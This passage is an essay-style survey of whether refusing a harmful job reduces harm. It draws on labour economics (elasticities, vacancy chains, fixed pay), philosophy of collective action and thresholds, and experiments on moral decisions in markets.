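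Measurements are scarce because economists can trace how employers respond to pay only when an event changes the supply of workers and nothing else, and such events are rare. The best-known studies look at taxes on earnings, and 80,000 Hours cites estimates from them of about 0.13 to 0.45. These estimates combine the responses of workers and employers, so they don't give a value for either e_S or e_D. They also mostly concern whether people work at all, and people probably move between industries more readily than they give up work.

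A few studies estimate the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer. Falch found 1.4 for Norwegian teachers at individual schools. For nurses at individual hospitals, Sullivan found between 1.3 and 3.8, but Staiger and colleagues later found only about 0.1. If e_D were 1, the estimates for nurses would put the share of work lost between 0.21 and 0.91. This range is only an illustration, because a nurse can change hospitals without leaving nursing.

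80,000 Hours considered 0.6 a reasonable estimate for qualified British doctors. Hospitals can't easily replace doctors with other staff, and people who have finished medical training usually want to practise, so the elasticities of demand and supply are probably both low. But the share of work lost depends on their relative size. If one is 0.1 and the other 0.4, the share is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which is which.

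Without good measurements, we have to judge how easily people can move between jobs. 80,000 Hours expected the share of work lost to be below one half in banking and consultancy, because people switch between those and similar fields when pay changes. It expected more than one half in charities, whose staff care about the work and won't leave over a slight fall in pay. A harmful industry could resemble either. If most engineers see weapons work as an ordinary job, a small pay rise will attract many of them. If most would need a large rise to overcome their objections, supply is inelastic and each refusal removes more work. Some of the labour-market studies discussed later measure this reluctance directly.

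MacAskill made very different assumptions about how much of a worker's impact would happen without her in good and harmful jobs. When he compared charity work with earning money to donate, he guessed that half of the good a charity worker does would happen anyway. For Sophie, the petrochemical engineer, he assumed that someone else would do all of the harm. Charity staff are probably harder to replace than engineers with transferable skills, so some difference is defensible, but the gap between half and all needs evidence.

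The share measures the harm prevented only if output falls in line with employment. Where firms can easily do without people, it may be far too high. The economist Robert Hall argued in 1991 that demand for labour is probably elastic, because firms can easily use other inputs instead. A high e_D gives a high share, but a factory that replaces its engineer with a machine has one post fewer and may produce just as many weapons. The remaining engineers might also work longer hours.

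### Queues and fixed pay

The formula assumes that pay can move. Sometimes unions or minimum-wage laws hold pay above the level at which everyone who wants the job could have one. Some firms also choose to pay more than they need to, hoping to get better work or keep their staff, which economists call paying efficiency wages. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Asian garment industry, where it assumes the minimum wage is high enough to leave willing workers without jobs. In such a market, employers hire as many people as before when one worker refuses, so the share of work lost is zero.

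A legal limit on the number of workers has the same effect. Kleiner and Krueger found that 29 per cent of American workers needed a government licence in 2006 and that licensed workers earned about 15 per cent more than others of similar skill. The extra pay suggests that licensing keeps some willing people out.

Where a profession limits the number of trainees, the effect of leaving depends on its timing. If someone turns down a place at medical school, the next applicant takes it, but a qualified doctor who quits is harder to replace, because other doctors may already have jobs and new ones take years to train. If such a profession were harmful, leaving after qualifying could therefore prevent more harm than never starting. However, the person who left would have taken a training place that might otherwise have gone to someone who would also have refused to do harm.

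Fixed pay can also be too low to fill every post. A government weapons laboratory that must follow a public pay scale might have 20 posts it can't fill. It already employs everyone who will accept that pay, so one refusal leaves it with one fewer worker. When pay is fixed, the share of a refuser's work that is lost can therefore be zero if there are more applicants than posts, or one if there are too few applicants.

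When there is a queue of applicants, a worker who stays away is fully replaced only while pay stays the same. An employer whose list of applicants shrinks may raise pay sooner than it otherwise would, and over several years the amount of work lost may move back towards what the formula gives.

### Time, ability and dominant employers

Markets also take time to adjust. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist later known for his research on AI safety, noted in a 2013 essay on replaceability that workers commit to an industry by training for it, and that firms commit to a number of workers by investing in equipment for them. He expected the delays to even out over many decisions and a long period.

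When a worker stays away, the share of their work that the industry loses can change over time, and the timing can matter for a particular harm. Suppose the share is two-thirds for the first two years, while few other people have the right training, and one quarter for the following eight. The industry loses about 3.3 years of work out of ten, including 1.3 in the first two years. If the danger comes from a weapon that will be ready within two years, the short-run share is the one to use. The short-run share isn't always higher, though. A firm in the middle of a project may pay almost anything to avoid leaving expensive equipment idle, in which case it will cut very few posts until the project ends.

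The formula also counts heads and ignores ability. If newcomers work at a fraction q of the refuser's rate and the non-replacement share is s, the fraction of her work that is lost is:

1 − q × (1 − s)

With a share of 0.2 and newcomers who do 90 per cent as much work as she did, the industry loses 28 per cent of her work. If they do 10 per cent more than she did, it still loses 12 per cent. Refusal is counterproductive in this market only if a keener replacement does over 25 per cent more than she did. In Williams's example, any rival who did more than George would make his refusal counterproductive, because Williams stipulated that the rival was certain to get the job.

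A state laboratory may be the only employer of some kinds of specialist, whereas the firms discussed so far compete for staff. With straight-line supply and demand curves, one worker's departure reduces employment less under a single employer than under competition, although 80,000 Hours thought it would reduce employment slightly more. Let b be the amount the wage must rise to attract one more worker, and d the amount the value of an extra worker falls with each one hired. Under competition, one departure reduces employment by b / (b + d), which is the earlier formula written with slopes. A single employer has to give everyone the higher wage, so each extra recruit costs it more than that recruit's own pay, and the reduction becomes b / (2b + d). If b and d are equal, one departure removes half a post under competition and a third of a post under a single employer.

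The article's mistake is easy to make because the cost of an extra recruit does rise twice as steeply for a single employer, and a steeper supply curve usually means a larger effect. But one departure shifts that cost curve by only half a worker. The employer had also been paying its last recruit less than she was worth to it, so it can afford to pay more for a replacement. The result can differ for curves of other shapes.

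### Following the vacancy chain

The formula gives the total effect on an industry but not the individual moves that produce it. In a 2012 thesis, Todd proposed a "Sophisticated Analysis" that accounts for the Iteration Effect by adding up the effects of every step in the vacancy chain.

Suppose an engineer leaves a weapons firm, and the firm replaces her with someone from a rival. The rival then hires from a carmaker, and the carmaker hires a graduate who had no job. All the weapons posts are filled again, and the lasting change is that the graduate has work. But if the rival can't find anyone and closes the post, the weapons industry has lost one worker. The engineer's old colleagues might never learn of this, because they saw her own post filled within weeks.

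We can put rough numbers on such a chain. Say that a weapons firm with a vacancy recruits from outside the industry half of the time, recruits from another weapons firm three times in ten, and gives up two times in ten. The chance p that a departure removes a weapons post is 0.2, plus 0.3 times the chance that the same thing happens at the rival:

p = 0.2 + 0.3p

So p is about 0.29, compared with 0.2 if we look only at the first firm. Delays also add up. If each firm takes three months to fill a vacancy and the chain passes through three weapons firms, the industry loses nine months of work, even if all three keep the post.

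Chains of replacement also change how much ability matters. For example, three laboratories might each hire one of the best three of four engineers, who would do 100, 90, 80 and 70 units of harm a year wherever they worked. The three hired would do 270 units in total. If the best engineer refused, the other two would each move up and the fourth would get a job, for a total of 240. The person who took her post would do only 10 units less than she would have done, but her refusal would prevent 30, because the other two posts would also each go to someone who does 10 units less. The harm prevented equals the gap between her and the last person hired.

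*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes the same process for good work. When a software developer joins one charity, the next-best candidate is free to join a second, and the second charity's developer moves to a third. Each charity ends up with a slightly better developer.

The refuser's next job sets off a chain of its own, which belongs in the same sum. Suppose she leaves the harmful industry with the share of 0.2 and joins a useful field, where one more worker adds 0.6 of a job. The effects are:

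- The harmful industry loses 0.2 of a worker and draws the other 0.8 from ordinary jobs.
- The useful field gains 0.6 of a worker, because her arrival pushes 0.4 of a worker out into ordinary jobs.
- Ordinary jobs lose 0.8 of a worker and gain 0.4, a net loss of 0.4.

The changes add up to zero if everyone works somewhere. Suppose a year's work does 100 units of harm in the harmful industry, 50 units of good in the useful field and 10 units of good in an ordinary job. Her move then yields a net gain of 20 + 30 − 4, or 46 units a year. Ignoring replacement would give 150. If she refused the job and did no work at all, the gain would be only 12 units, because the harmful industry would still draw 0.8 of a worker from ordinary jobs.

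80,000 Hours' early article on banking mentioned that a displaced banker sets off a chain of further job changes, and that someone who refuses a banking job takes a different job that another person would have had. It concluded that these effects are small because banking is so competitive. Strong competition does suggest that the bank will find someone about as good, but it is very weak evidence about the jobs at the other end of the chain or about how much the refuser could do elsewhere.

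In his thesis, Todd also defended what he called the Dominance Thesis, that the consequences of a job, added up in this way, usually settle which career is ethically preferable. He considered the objections that some acts are off limits whatever good they do and that taking a harmful job may send a bad signal, but he thought the consequences were often large enough to outweigh both. Even readers who agree will find the consequences hard to estimate. If the non-replacement share in the harmful industry were 0.67 instead of 0.2, the engineer's 46 units would become about 97.

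### Christiano's answer

Todd called Christiano's essay the best attempt he knew of to model the problem. Christiano gave a series of answers, each, he hoped, less naive than the last. A person might first consider only what she would do in the job. She might then notice that someone else would do it anyway, and decide that only her salary matters, along with anything she would do differently, such as sabotaging the company. Next she might compare the elasticities of supply and demand. Christiano thought supply was very elastic in most industries, because workers whose pay falls go elsewhere, so her choice would barely change how much of the work got done, which again seems to leave only the salary.

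Christiano next followed the chain of people the worker displaces. Each move affects wages slightly, and the total effect is too complicated to predict, so he compared the whole economy with and without her. If the economy uses labour fairly efficiently in both cases, adding her allows a bit more of whatever work it rewards most at the margin, regardless of which job she holds.

He qualified this in two ways. Governments and philanthropists pay for some work that would otherwise earn little, so the work that gets done is the best rewarded, which is not necessarily the most productive. Workers also have different skills, and one who uses a rare skill adds more of that kind of work. But if plenty of other people are undecided between two kinds of work, they will move to offset her choice, so even her choice of which skill to use stops mattering.

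Christiano's last step explains why an engineer who gave up weapons work for another job might achieve something, even though the reasoning so far implies that she would not. Workers differ in their values as well as their skills. If everyone chose jobs for the money, the jobs that got done would be those that produced the most economic value, whereas a different set would get done if everyone chose jobs for the good they did. Real workforces have a mixture of motives, so a person who chooses on moral grounds slightly shifts that mixture and, with it, the work that people do.

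The $4 rise in the earlier example shows how this could happen. Weapons firms have to pay a little more because one engineer objects to weapons, and at the higher wage they keep 0.2 fewer posts. A tiny change in the values of a whole labour force can therefore remove a noticeable fraction of one person's work. Christiano's account is consistent with the elasticity formula here, but it gives no figure.

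Similarly, he argued that a person's spending slightly changes what society as a whole will pay for, so comparing a career with a donation means comparing a shift in "what people are willing to work for" with a shift in what they will pay for.

The argument depends on markets working reasonably well, so it fits poorly where many people are queuing for jobs at a fixed wage. Christiano added that it fails if someone's values are so unusual that she takes jobs nobody else would consider, unless people can bargain explicitly with one another. He was unsure that his later steps were reasonable and hoped people who knew more economics would correct them.

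### Whether the hiring bar moves

Kuhn thought many firms didn't fit this picture at all. His example was Jane Street, a trading firm that he believed hired every qualified person it could find. If he was right, the firm practised threshold hiring, and each refusal left it a whole person short. (Kuhn strongly believed that Jane Street did nothing unethical. He used it because altruists often went there to earn money to give away.)

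Economists might object that a firm so short of people should raise its pay. Kuhn replied that technical talent was so scarce that even a large rise might attract few extra people. He also thought that profitable firms face less pressure to hire rationally, and that their actual behaviour is what matters. His evidence was his own experience in software and finance, which he called "highly anecdotal". His point about scarcity fits the standard model, because if higher pay attracts almost nobody, e_S is close to zero and the share of work lost is close to one.

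Christiano replied in the comments by asking how a firm sets its hiring threshold. A sensible trading firm hires anyone who will bring in more than they cost. How much a new trader can bring in depends on how many other traders, at that firm and its rivals, are pursuing the same opportunities. When people leave finance, they leave some of those opportunities behind, so a candidate who was not quite good enough before becomes worth hiring. The threshold slowly falls as people leave and rises as people enter. It looks to each manager like a fixed standard with no limit on numbers, but across the sector other people still make up part of the loss.

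Christiano's evidence was also informal. People he had talked to in finance seemed to agree that extra traders bring diminishing returns across the sector, even if no single firm notices them. His argument is persuasive for trading, where firms compete for the same profits. Kuhn could still be right in the short term, since a hiring bar that moves slowly would replace little of the work lost in a worker's first year away. 80,000 Hours agreed with Kuhn about very specialised jobs. It thought that joining GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had trouble finding suitable staff, would add close to one whole employee, but it expected such cases to be rare in entry-level jobs.

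The two also disagreed about what to do when hiring is hard to observe. Kuhn argued that employees know little about salaries and firms struggle to judge applicants, so working out what would have happened without a given worker is nearly impossible. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to distrust simple stories, but he saw no reason to assume, out of ignorance, that one refusal means one worker fewer. He preferred to start from the elasticities unless there was clear evidence against them. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The employer may be able to say whether other candidates are waiting, but it won't know what happens further along the chain of replacements or how hiring standards will change across the field.

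Christiano's reply would fail in a field where good people make one another more productive. If a brilliant researcher's ideas create work for five others, her departure makes those five less valuable to the firm. The firm would then raise its hiring bar, and the field could lose more than one worker's labour.

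## When one more refusal could stop a project

Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each eating one villager's entire meal. The next week they have qualms about robbing the same people again, until they notice that each of the 100 plates holds 100 baked beans. Each bandit then takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the story as saying that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can notice the loss of one bean.

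Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the loss, which is 100 beans, or one lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility. It applies where small contributions add up steadily, even though each is too slight to notice. An engineer whose work adds a trace of pollution to the air that a million people breathe is in the same position as the bandits, and the calculations so far have treated her as responsible for her share of the harm.

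Other harms depend on whether a threshold is reached. Pomona College's notes give Glover's example of an election, where votes beyond a majority change nothing. A weapons project may need a minimum number of engineers, and its directors may cancel it after enough failed attempts to hire. Dividing the total effect equally among the participants is misleading in such cases. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) borrows an example in which five people save 25 lives, although four of them could have done it alone. If each took credit for five lives, the fifth could justify joining the others even when she could have saved someone else instead. Likewise, a person who refuses to join an overstaffed project can't claim a share of the credit if it eventually collapses. She needs to know how likely her refusal is to cause the collapse.

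### One chance in fifty

Kagan's main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of her purchase is an order for one more chicken. (An expected effect is the sum of each possible effect multiplied by its probability.) She doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because a crate twice as big is ordered half as often.

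The same reasoning can be applied to jobs. Suppose that in a harmful industry every 50th refusal leads an employer to cancel work worth 50 posts. An engineer who has no idea how many other people have refused has a 1 in 50 chance of being the 50th:

expected effect = 1/50 × 50 posts = 1 post

She will probably achieve nothing, but her refusal is worth as much on average as one that removes exactly one post for certain.

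A person's refusal makes a difference if the total number of refusals is an exact multiple of 50, which isn't quite the same as being 50th in line. Kagan made this correction to his own argument. If 150 people refuse in a year, employers cancel three blocks of 50 posts. Had any one of the 150 accepted, employers would have cancelled only two blocks, so each of them can truthfully say that their refusal removed 50 posts. If 167 people refuse, employers still cancel three blocks, but no single refusal made a difference, because 166 would have had the same result. Someone with no information about the total should put the chance that it is an exact multiple of 50 at 1 in 50.

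The calculation gives exactly one post only because the number of refusals needed equals the number of posts lost. Kagan had reason to expect such a match for chickens because a butcher who regularly ordered more than he sold would be left with rotting birds. Employers have no equally strong reason to cut one post per refusal. If the 50th refusal ended a programme with 200 posts, the expected effect of each refusal would be four posts, but only 0.2 if it led the employer to cut ten.

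Kagan also accepted that the argument fails when a shopper knows her purchase will not trigger an order, though he considered such knowledge rare. If she somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, she would know that her purchase, the 67th, could not trigger one. He thought that someone who judges acts by their consequences would then have no objection to her purchase, apart from its influence on other people.

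### A firm with spare staff

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know enough to reject the claim that one person's choice has an expected effect close to the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 if he ever sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that her purchase won't push sales past 18,000. Buying a T-shirt therefore raises expected production by close to zero, far less than one T-shirt.

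Richard's surplus is a buffer: slack that absorbs small changes before they reach the person who decides how much to produce. Budolfson thinks buffers exist throughout real supply chains, and that their reliability matters more than their size. He compares the shopper to a voter who knows one candidate has a safe lead. In both cases, the chance of changing the outcome depends much more on the distance to the threshold than on the number of people involved.

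An employer can protect a project from refusals by assigning more people than it needs. Suppose a weapons firm gives 120 engineers to a project that needs 100. The project gets the same work done with any number from 100 to 120, but the firm cancels it if the number falls to 99. Each post has a 5 per cent chance of being empty, independently of the others. One engineer's refusal stops the project only if exactly 20 of the other 119 posts are empty. On average about six are, and the chance of exactly 20 is roughly 1 in 700,000. Stopping the project would remove 100 posts' worth of work, so the expected effect of one refusal is about 0.00015 of a post. If all 120 engineers refused, the same loss divided among them would average 0.83 of a post per refusal, over 5,000 times as much.

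### Whether buffers defeat the argument

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move tipping points without removing them. If a buffer makes tipping points rarer but their effects proportionally bigger, the expected effect stays the same. Budolfson denies that the effects grow enough to compensate. He points out that ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, even when the price of beef changes slightly. Hedden answers that this holds only in the short run, because lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to invest next year, and a few may switch to sheep or quit ranching.

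Hedden also replies that a shopper can know that buffers exist without knowing where the tipping points are. Budolfson stipulated the facts about Richard's sales, but even industry experts could not say how close the world's chicken producers are to their next change of plan. Hedden argues that a shopper who doesn't know this should treat her purchase as having roughly the average effect.

At the weapons firm, the engineer's chance of stopping the project depends heavily on whether she can rule out events that would make many people leave at once. The figure of 1 in 700,000 is based on people leaving independently. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of a scandal that would leave each post with a one in six chance of being empty. After such a scandal, about 20 of the other posts would be vacant, and the chance of exactly 20 would be about 10 per cent. The chance that her refusal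 would stop the project rises to about 1 in 200, and the expected effect of refusing rises to half a post. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a scandal. Departures can also cause further departures. Glover called such processes spirals and gave the example of a political party that loses voters because it already looks like a lost cause. Engineers may likewise leave a shrinking team because they have to cover for those who have gone.

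Hedden concedes that not knowing how close demand is to the tipping point doesn't help the case for refusing if somebody deliberately keeps the two apart. He saw little sign of this in farming, where many independent producers each control a small part of the supply. The exception fits employers better, because a single firm decides how many engineers to keep in reserve and may choose that number so that no resignation can threaten the project. An engineer who knows this has good reason to think the project is far from the tipping point, even if she doesn't know the numbers.

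*Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of buffer. In the first, an egg producer might restock a warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The warehouse then affects only the size of each restocking, and a shopper who doesn't know how full it is has the same expected effect as she would without the warehouse. The second kind is waste that stays the same whatever one shopper does, such as chickens that spoil because tracking them would cost too much. She can't infer anything from this waste about whether her purchase will change the next order.

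A firm that let its reserve of engineers run down from 20 to zero and then recruited 20 at once would resemble the egg warehouse. A firm that filled each vacancy as it arose would stay far from cancelling a project, but it would have to hire those people from somewhere. McMullen and Halteman argue that in a competitive industry a small fall in price has little effect on most producers but matters to the weakest, which were already close to closing. The response may take six months to a year. The labour equivalent is a vacancy chain that ends when a struggling laboratory can't replace someone and cancels a project.

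McMullen and Halteman also argue that competition keeps buffers small, because farms and grocers with thin profit margins can't afford much waste. This is persuasive for a contractor that bids against many rivals, but less so for a government laboratory or a very profitable firm, which can pay idle staff for years. McMullen and Halteman accept that government price support could make a market less responsive, though they think it only delays the response.

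Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest when an employer has money to spare, deliberately keeps a generous reserve, and can expect people to leave one at a time. The expected-value argument is stronger when margins are thin and a common cause could drive many people away at once. An insider may be able to tell which situation she is in. If her team has exactly the twelve engineers it needs and no one else has the training, she can see that her own departure could stop the work without using a formula for unknown tipping points.

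These four works are mostly about shoppers, with some discussion of voters and electricity users. Applying them to jobs is an inference, and nobody in this debate has measured how often a refusal ends a project. The biggest difference is that an employer usually advertises a job again after someone refuses it, whereas a butcher doesn't look for a new customer each time someone decides not to buy a chicken.

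### When somebody fills the vacancy

A refusal that another applicant fills at once leaves the team no smaller, so it brings cancellation no closer. The 1 in 50 example has to count gaps that remain, not people who say no. If only a fifth of refusals leave a lasting gap, it takes 250 refusals on average to produce the 50 gaps that cancel a block of work:

expected effect = 1/250 × 50 posts = 0.2 of a post

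This matches the earlier formula for a market with a non-replacement share of 0.2, so someone whose estimate of the posts lost per refusal already includes cancellations shouldn't discount it again for replacement.

Shoppers face a weaker version of the same problem. McMullen and Halteman discuss the philosopher Ted Warfield's argument that when some people stop eating meat, its price falls and others eat more. Similarly, when engineers refuse a job, the wage rises and others apply.

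A temporary vacancy can have a permanent effect if it is open when directors decide what to cancel. Suppose they review their projects once a year and cancel 50 posts' worth of work for every 50 posts that are empty that day. A vacancy that lasts three months has a 1 in 4 chance of being open at the review. If it is open, it has a 1 in 50 chance of completing a group of 50 and causing 50 posts' worth of work to be cancelled, so the expected effect is a quarter of a post. If the work is cancelled, the person who would have filled the job a month later has no project to join. In the first section, a three-month delay prevented only three months of harm, but here it could prevent all the harm the project would have gone on to do.

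If the directors instead hold their review just after the annual intake of graduates, there will be hardly any vacancies, and a refusal made months earlier will have very little effect.

### Refusing together

A group can stop a project even if no member could stop it alone. Suppose the weapons firm starts with all 120 posts filled and cannot replace anyone in time. If 30 engineers leave, 90 remain and the project ends. Yet each of the 30 can say that the project would have ended even if she had stayed, because 29 departures would have been enough. And if all 120 stay, each can say that her leaving alone would have changed nothing.

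One response is to judge the group as well as its members, as Parfit did with sets of acts. Kagan thought this left a gap. Even if 120 engineers together have a duty to stop the project, it isn't clear that any one of them has a duty to do her part when the other 119 are ignoring theirs, or what she should do if the group's duty conflicts with her duties as an individual. An engineer with a family to support may reasonably ask why she should give up her salary when it takes 21 refusals to stop the project and nobody else has refused.

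A conditional pledge addresses her worry directly. Each engineer promises to leave if, and only if, a stated number of others make the same promise. It works as follows:

1. The organisers estimate how many departures would stop the project. With 120 engineers and a minimum of 100, they need 21.
2. They add a margin for replacements. If the firm could replace a third of the leavers before it had to cancel, 32 departures would leave at least 21 gaps.
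3. Someone the signers trust collects the names and keeps them secret until there are 32.
4. If the total reaches 32, everyone leaves on the same day. If it doesn't, nobody leaves and nobody learns who signed.

Economists call such arrangements assurance contracts, and crowdfunding sites use them when they charge backers only if a campaign reaches its target. The pledge removes the risk of resigning alone for nothing. It can also make each person's choice decisive again, because if exactly 32 people have signed and all 32 must leave to stop the project, any one of them can save it by backing out.

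That makes the pledge fragile, because it fails if one signer backs out. Organisers could ask for 40 signatures instead, but then each signer is dispensable again and may be tempted to stay while the other 39 resign. Some sympathisers may also not sign, hoping that enough others will. A promise to resign is hard to enforce, so the pledge depends heavily on whether the signers trust one another. The employer may hear of the pledge and build up its reserve, or offer some of the signers more money.

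Even without a pledge, an engineer's choice might be evidence of what people like her will choose. Suppose 30 colleagues share her training, her information and most of her values, and she can't talk to any of them. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they will leave if she does and a 40 per cent chance if she stays. The difference arises solely because they reason as she does. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice partly by what it indicates about the rest of the world, so it counts the project as 20 percentage points more likely to end if she leaves. With 100 posts' worth of work at stake, that difference is worth 20 posts. Causal decision theory counts only what her choice causes, and it gives the correlation no weight because her choice doesn't affect her colleagues' choices.

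The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that people who know they are equally rational should treat their choices as a single choice. If they must all reach the same answer, either everybody leaves or everybody stays, and it is better if everybody leaves. Hofstadter's argument relies on a prediction about how particular people will behave, unlike the question "What if everyone did that?", which Glover rejected.

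The weak point is the prediction that an engineer's colleagues will choose as she does. Thirty exact copies of her would, but real colleagues have different savings, families and temperaments. If she has agonised over her job for months, she may have little in common with those who have never thought about it. Even if her colleagues do reason as she does, the firm can replace everyone who leaves unless the applicants for their jobs reason that way too. Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to talk to her colleagues, because a conversation can change what they do.

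### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that the search for a decisive refusal rests on a mistake. She accepts that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have too small a chance to matter in practice, but she denies that this makes them useless (Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). For example, many voters in a large election think their vote makes some progress towards electing their candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the result, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

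Her standard example, which she takes from Parfit, has 10,000 people with a pint of water each and 10,000 thirsty men in a desert. The donors can pour their pints into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. One pint adds about a drop to each man's drink, too little for him to feel. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out Nefsky's conditions for saying that a donor could still help. Her act must be of a kind that could be part of what causes the good outcome, and at the time she acts it must be possible that:

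- the outcome will come about;
- it will fail to come about;
- it will fail at least partly because too few people acted in that way.

The last condition excludes superfluous contributions. In Nefsky's example, a driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and then adds more coins. An officer sees the later time on the meter and doesn't give her a ticket. The extra coins played a part in this, but they didn't help, because she was never at risk of a ticket for paying too little.

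Many refusals pass this test. The engineer at the overstaffed weapons firm has a 1 in 700,000 chance of making the decisive refusal, but she could still help to stop the project if she leaves a gap and the project might survive because too few people left. A refusal passes less easily when another applicant takes the job at once, because it leaves no gap that could help cause the cancellation. It would need some other effect, such as persuading a colleague to leave. Nefsky's view therefore answers an engineer who thinks one fewer worker won't matter, but only partly answers one who expects to be replaced.

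Christopher Kutz bases his account of complicity on a person's intention to do his share. This suggests that one reason to join a good cause is to do one's part in it. Nefsky (2023) objects, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, that this doesn't reassure somebody who thinks her contribution is useless, because she can't see how a useless act would be her part. If taking part only means expressing support, someone asked to donate water could keep it and hold up a banner instead. By the same reasoning, an engineer could keep her job on a harmful project and wear a badge opposing it. Nefsky concludes that we first have to show how an individual act could advance the result, after which participation and fairness can add to the reasons for doing it.

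Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky has shown this. He changes the desert example so that the other 9,999 pints come from one machine, which will release either all of them or none. The donor's pint seems pointless, because nobody will notice it either way, yet the three conditions still appear to hold. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so the outcome can't fail for lack of acts. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to contribute as a human donor, and finds it implausible that replacing people with machines removes the reason to give. In a workplace version, a subcontractor is about to decide whether to withdraw all 30 of its engineers. If it does, the project ends, and if it doesn't, one more resignation won't end it. An engineer employed elsewhere on the project would seem to meet Nefsky's conditions, but it is hard to see what she would add by leaving.

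Even if a refusal helps, it may help too little to justify a large sacrifice. Nefsky considers the resulting duty an imperfect one, which requires people to act in the right way often enough but not on every occasion. Someone worried about the climate should avoid driving and flying much of the time, but one Sunday drive isn't wrong in itself. This suits choices that people make hundreds of times. An engineer deciding whether to spend ten years at a weapons laboratory has less latitude, because she may make only three or four such choices in her life.

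## Laboratory experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

Economists have tested the excuse that someone else will do it by offering volunteers money to harm a third party and varying whether a refusal would prevent the harm. These experiments can show whether people behave worse when they believe they are replaceable, and whether conscientious people reduce the total harm in a small market. Because the experimenter decides in advance what happens when somebody refuses, they can't measure how replaceable a real engineer is.

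### Ten euros or the life of a mouse

Much of this research began with *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave volunteers in Bonn a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a mouse. The volunteers first watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas. The mice they could save were surplus animals from research laboratories, which would otherwise have killed them. Falk and Szech bought and looked after the ones that volunteers saved.

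In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46 per cent of the people who decided alone accepted €10 in exchange for a mouse's death. Other volunteers bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the sellers were willing at least once to settle for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower people's moral values.

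Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that the people who decided alone had chosen once, whereas the traders had ten rounds. They tested both individual decisions and trading, each with one round and with ten. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or leave the money and have the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. With one round, 41.2 per cent of those deciding alone and 41.8 per cent of those bargaining gave up the donation for ten francs or less. With ten rounds, the figures rose to 69.4 and 74.5 per cent, and the gap between them was not statistically significant, so repetition rather than the market explained the fall in moral standards.

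Part of the rise comes from both studies scoring people by their least moral round. About 40 per cent of the students who decided alone ten times gave the same answer every time, and they were no more selfish than those who chose only once. Of the others, nine in ten accepted ten francs or less in at least one round, but only 42 per cent did so in every round. When Bartling and colleagues scored people by their typical round instead, about 57 per cent accepted ten francs or less in each ten-round version, still well above 41 per cent. They suggested that doing the right thing in one round may leave people feeling entitled to do worse in another, though they had not designed the experiment to test this. They also stressed that they had not shown that markets never erode morals.

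Neither experiment directly tests the excuse that someone else will do it. In a two-person bargain, either person can save the mouse or the donation by refusing, so neither can truthfully say that the harm would happen anyway.

### Eight people and eight mice

A later experiment, reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), gave some participants the excuse that someone else would do it. It compared 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse with 128 people in groups of eight. Each member of a group could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose. If anyone took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. A refusal was therefore pivotal, meaning that it decided the outcome, only if the other seven also refused.

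People were more likely to take the money in groups than alone, even though a refusal that decided the outcome would have saved eight mice instead of one. At least one person in every group took the money, so all 128 of the groups' mice died.

Whether this was a moral failure or a sensible response to the odds depends on what people expected of the others. If each of the other seven takes the money with probability p, then:

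expected mice saved by refusing = 8 × (1 − p)⁷

If each of the others in the group has a 46 per cent chance of taking the money, matching the share who took it alone in the 2013 experiment, a refusal saves only about 0.11 of a mouse on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, a refusal saves 3.8 mice on average. Someone who cares only about the number of mice saved has more reason to refuse in a group than alone if she expects fewer than about 26 per cent of the others to take the money, and less reason if she expects more to.

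People who said their choice was less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money, which fits this reasoning. However, they stated their beliefs just after choosing, so they might have exaggerated other people's selfishness to excuse their own. To check, Falk and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer. They also asked outsiders to predict the results. The outsiders' predictions were close to the participants' beliefs, which makes it less likely that participants exaggerated to excuse themselves.

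In the second experiment, people in groups were again more selfish than those deciding alone. When people made the choice a second time, only those in groups became more selfish. In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, refusing it meant giving up €10 without bringing the donation back. Almost nobody after that refused, though someone following Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle would have.

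These groups resemble the overstaffed weapons project more than a single vacancy. All eight people could take €10, and nobody replaced anyone who refused. An experiment that tests replacement needs a harmful opportunity that one person can refuse and another can then take.

### Markets in which anyone can take over a trade

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) built a market in which trading did harm. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, one unit at a time. Each trade earned the buyer and seller some money and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the pair €3.80 to share, but the last ones gave them only €0.20. In a practice round with no donations at stake, traders made every possible trade, so any trades missing from the later rounds reflect reluctance to do harm.

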